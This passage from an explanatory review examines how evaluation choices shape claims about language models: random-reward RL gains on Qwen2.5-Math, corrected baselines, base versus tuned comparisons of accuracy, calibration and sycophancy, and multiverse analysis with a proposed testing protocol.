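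Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while the cap for a token at 85% would be 102%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing Python code, without running it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers.

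More frequent use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If accuracy on answers with code and on answers without it had not changed, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even using code in every answer would have lifted it only to 60.9%, but training with random rewards raised it to 70.8%.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with different algorithms and random seeds. In theory, random rewards should leave performance unchanged on average, since they don't favour any behaviour over another. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true gradient. GRPO improved it with one seed and worsened it with another. The 21.4-point gain is therefore not a dependable effect of random rewards, even on the same model.

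Memorised test problems are another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But contamination is probably not the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help in uncontaminated settings too, and the review describes the question as open.

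The contrast between Qwen and other families is also less clear than it first seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found gains from random rewards in OLMo 2. It compared the checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining, training both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The midtraining checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more. The effect can therefore differ between two checkpoints of one model, so the model family alone does not reliably predict it.

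### How much of the gain remains

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official figures or standardised tests, and found that most of the papers had understated them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they replaced Shao and colleagues' score of 49.4% with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. The table shows the trained models' gains over this corrected score and over the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues reported with no template.

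| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Wrong labels | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

A reader of Chandak and colleagues' forum post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, raised the good objection that the better test setup behind the corrected base scores might have raised the trained models' scores as well. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally take the same test, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights were not public. They are still right on the narrower point that a gain is no evidence of better reasoning if a better prompt can reproduce it. The Shao team itself reports in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious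 Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt raised the base model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested base and RL-trained models under one setup, choosing the best sampling settings for each. Three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base by 12.2 to 15.1 points on MATH-500. Roughly half of the 29-point gain that Shao and colleagues found with correct rewards therefore seems to remain when the base model is tested fairly, although these versions used different training recipes from Shao's. On AIME 2025, the same three models scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, against 8.7% for the base, so their gains did not carry over to newer problems.

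Some reported gains disappeared on retesting. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% for three small models, which they trained by reinforcement learning from an already distilled model. Averaged over ten random seeds, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for their starting model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

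Tuning can still produce large gains. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base model with reinforcement learning, scored 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 64.6% for the base, and 15.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 0%. It also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base on both tests.

### Base models ahead on school mathematics

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) reported that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K by up to 32.67 points. The table shows pass@20, first without examples in the prompt and then with eight.

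| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 86.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
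| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

With eight examples, the large gaps close, and the base and tuned versions each score higher in four of the model pairs. Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models depend more than base models on examples to bring out their reasoning. But without examples, the tuned Qwen3 0.6B beats the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, by 17 points on school mathematics. A fault in how the test prompted for answers or read them explains this better than a lack of reasoning ability in Kimi K2.

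Base models could write freely, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then picked out the first final answer. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured format, and a program then repaired any malformed output and parsed it. A correct solution in the wrong format could therefore count as a failure for a tuned model but not for a base model. The researchers' own results on MATH-500 depended heavily on scoring, since changing the grading software shrank the base model's lead for Qwen3 14B from 10.8 points to 0.8.

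The sampling methods also favoured the base models. For each base model, the researchers started the 20 attempts with 20 different first tokens and then decoded greedily. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05. If two tokens would otherwise have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less likely one appears about once in 3,300 draws at that temperature. The tuned models' 20 attempts were probably often near copies of each other, so their pass@20 was closer to their single-attempt accuracy.

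Munjal and colleagues leave to future work a comparison that uses the same sampling method for base and tuned models. A fair test would also need the same answer extractor for both, because more varied attempts would not help the tuned models if the extractor still rejected correct answers.

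## Varying all the choices at once

Changing one choice at a time can be misleading about the effect of changing several together. In Luan and colleagues' tests of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, for example, adding solved examples and simplifying the layout together raised the score by far more than the sum of their separate gains.

Running every combination avoids this problem. A specification is one complete set of choices (the two checkpoints, the prompt, the decoding, the data and the measure). In a multiverse analysis, which psychologists introduced in 2016, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every resulting specification and report all the results. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest and marks the options behind each one, so readers can see which choices matter. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the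 two methods differ in their graphs and in the specification curve's use of statistical tests.

Both methods make it harder to report only the convenient results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of hypotheses that researchers test on data labelled by language models. Varying the model and prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses. Deliberately choosing the settings could reverse the sign of 68% of the significant effects.

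### From a list of choices to a curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, include a specification only if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. One of their examples is a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to rate a name's femininity, produced 1,728 specifications.

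Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 of these specifications, or 99%, but only 37 results were statistically significant, and the estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more. To see what chance would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all the specifications on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 datasets. The data therefore give the claim very little support, even though almost every estimate has the predicted sign.

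### Multiverses of language-model tests

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary many choices at once when testing language models, mostly models that stand in for survey respondents or judge other models' answers. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, crossed the model, persona, framing, temperature and other prompt choices on three questions from a US election survey. The design has 2,592 combinations, and the study tested 600 specifications. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that a few such decisions substantially changed how closely simulated people matched real ones. A setup that reproduced one feature of the human data well could fail completely on another, so researchers cannot find one best setup and reuse it.

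How much these choices matter depends on the task. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) crossed prompt detail, reasoning effort and model into 60 designs for marking answers as correct or incorrect. All 60 produced the same verdict on 429 of 600 answers. The judges were shown the correct answer, which probably explains much of the agreement.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gave GPT-4.1 a harder judging task, choosing the better of two answers without an answer key. It compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts under eight setups, which varied the judging criteria, the task description and whether the judge reasoned before its verdict. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in every run. On a scale where 50 means the two models are level, GPT-4.1 mini scored about 53 or 54 in the four setups with reasoning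 and between 49 and 50 in the four without. Whether it appeared to lead therefore depended on whether the judge reasoned first, although the prompts without reasoning also dropped some other instructions.

Yorke also repeated every setup unchanged. At a temperature of zero, rerunning the default setup still changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, so a raw comparison of two setups exaggerates the effect of the instructions. Yorke corrects for this by subtracting the average disagreement between reruns of each setup. Outcomes differed on 41.6% of prompts between the default setup and one that asked only for a verdict, whose own reruns differed on 5.6%. The excess is

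41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 percentage points.

### Forty-eight calibration comparisons

Some published comparisons of base and tuned models vary enough choices together to serve as a small multiverse analysis. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of models on four measures of confidence, and ran each tuned model with and without its chat template. This gives 48 comparisons of a tuned model with its base model, and 24 of a tuned model with and without the template. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows how often expected calibration error (ECE) rose and by how much it changed.

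| Confidence measure | Higher in tuned model | Tuned minus base | Higher with template | Template minus plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters | 12 of 12 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 6 of 6 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| P(True) | 12 of 12 | 0.04 to 0.63 | 3 of 6 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Percentage | 12 of 12 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 4 of 6 | −0.14 to 0.20 |
| Phrase | 12 of 12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 5 of 6 | −0.07 to 0.14 |
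| All | 48 of 48 | 0.02 to 0.63 | 18 of 24 | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The tuned model has the higher error in every comparison, but the size of the increase varies widely. The median increase is 0.13. Both increases above 0.5 come from Gemma 3 4B on P(True), and without that combination the largest increase is 0.30.

The template's effect is less consistent, even in direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the error of the letter probabilities by 0.05 and lowered the error of stated percentages by 0.14. A researcher who published only one of these measures could truthfully report either that the template harms this model's calibration or that it helps. One of the six decreases, for Gemma 3 4B, is only 0.0002. A count of increases and decreases should put changes that small in a separate category.

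### Nine sycophancy comparisons

Yang and colleagues tested three models on three sycophancy benchmarks, which gives nine comparisons between a base and a final model. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | −23.3 | −10.5 | −13.3 |
| Opinion | +20.3 | +21.9 | +21.4 |
| ELEPHANT | +33.3 | +33.9 | +26.5 |

Sycophancy rises in six of the nine comparisons, but whether it rises or falls depends only on the benchmark, since all the models change in the same direction on any one benchmark. Scores rise on two benchmarks and fall on the third, SycEval. It would therefore be misleading to say that post-training "usually" increases sycophancy, because three more benchmarks like SycEval could change the count to six in 18.

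The average of the nine changes, +12.2 points, is no more informative, because it mixes abandoning correct answers with agreeing about politics and validating people's feelings. These benchmarks test different claims, so by the standard of Simonsohn and colleagues they do not belong in one multiverse. It is better to report a separate result for each of the three benchmarks, each based on three models.

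Even the neat pattern within SycEval depends on combining its two subjects, since SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 became worse at defending correct medical answers.

### The limits of counting

The 48 calibration comparisons are far from independent. They use the same test, and each base score appears in two comparisons, so a base score that was low by chance would inflate both. If the comparisons were independent and tuning had no effect, all 48 would come out in the predicted direction about once in 281 trillion tries. Counting each pair of models only once raises that chance to one in 64, and counting each of the three developers only once raises it to one in eight.

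Simonsohn and colleagues show how much this matters with an experiment that sent made-up résumés to employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls in all 90 specifications. Yet the p-value for this agreement was 0.125, because a quarter of the shuffled datasets also gave all 90 results the same sign (the test counts ties as half). The finding was still robust, because 85 of the 90 results were statistically significant and shuffled data almost never produced that many.

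Researchers can run a similar test on base and tuned models by swapping the labels "base" and "tuned" within pairs, which simulates the results they would expect if tuning had no consistent effect. Six pairs allow only 64 arrangements of the labels, so the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/64, however many prompts and measures the researchers add. Those additions can show whether a result depends on the test, but researchers need more models to learn whether it holds for other models.

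More questions do not solve the problem either. Messing divides the error in an evaluation among its sources, including the questions, the prompts and the judges. A simplified version for the average score on N questions and V prompt wordings is

error variance = (question variance)/N + (prompt variance)/V.

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across wordings. The question variance is then 0.16, and the prompt variance is 0.0009.

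| Questions | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 9 | 2.2 points |

Using 25 times as many questions helps less than rewording the original ones. In the second row, a standard error that accounts only for variation across questions would be 0.4 points, which would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Equal weighting is another weakness, because some specifications are worse tests than others. In half of the 48 calibration comparisons, the tuned model has a chat template and the base model does not, so the format changes along with the weights. The other 24 use the same plain prompt for both models, which makes them much better evidence for a claim about the weights alone. The tuned model has the higher error in all 24, but the median increase is 0.10, compared with 0.16 when the format also changes.

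Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide which specifications are valid, and that experts will choose different sets. Publishing the result of every specification lets readers exclude the ones they reject and recount the rest. For prompts, Messing treats wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer, for example, may change what the test measures.

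Averaging across specifications does not remove an error that they all share. Munjal and colleagues' test probably rejected many correct answers from tuned models because of how the answers were formatted. Testing every combination of ten prompts and ten temperatures would not have corrected this, and all 100 results could have had the same error.

A multiverse also can't show how the choices its designer held fixed affect the results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on MMLU and did not vary the temperature, and both choices could matter a great deal. In a study by He and colleagues, a temperature of 2.5 lowered a tuned model's error in most MMLU subjects, so some of the 48 signs might well reverse at that setting. Proskurina and colleagues, who used other tests too and asked only about the chosen option, found that tuning often improved the calibration of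 stated confidence.

Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons also keep the base fixed, although using the model from the end of midtraining as the base would turn SmolLM3's fall on SycEval into a rise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which measures how AI judges' preferences depend on model family, has a similar example. Its estimate was at least 0.039 in all 72 specifications of its multiverse, but removing one judge, Qwen, lowered the main estimate from 0.067 to 0.037.

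### A protocol for new comparisons

Before running any tests, the researcher should write down the claim, including the property and the training stage it concerns. The table lists a reasonable set of choices to vary in combination.

| Choice | Options to cross |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The final model against the checkpoint before midtraining and the one directly before SFT, in at least three lineages; every stage in between if the claim names a stage |
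| Prompts | The same plain prompt for both models, the same chat template for both, and the best prompt found for each with equal effort; several wordings of each |
| Temperatures | 1.0 for both, each developer's recommended setting, and matched entropy unless the claim is about randomness |
| Measures | At least two measures of the same property, such as average distance in meaning and the number of distinct meanings for semantic diversity |

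With one wording per prompt, this comes to 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications per lineage. These need only 27 runs, because each of the three checkpoints is tested under nine combinations of prompt and temperature, and both measures can use the same outputs. Tests of answer-letter probabilities need even fewer runs, since a researcher can recalculate them at any temperature from the saved logits.

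If the full set costs too much, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of it. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the choices, to find out which ones are worth spending money on. In one of Messing's examples, a safety benchmark, the choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, most of the variance came from the questions.

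Yorke advises choosing the alternative setups in advance and repeating each one unchanged. The published results should then include:

- the number of increases, decreases and changes too small to distinguish from a rerun, separately for each lineage and each property;
- the median change and the full range, with intervals from resampling whole questions, so that all the results for one question stay together;
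- the choices that reverse the sign, alone or in combination;
- the share of usable answers from each model in each specification, and the reason for every exclusion;
- the choices that stayed fixed, such as the language, the dataset or the size of the models.
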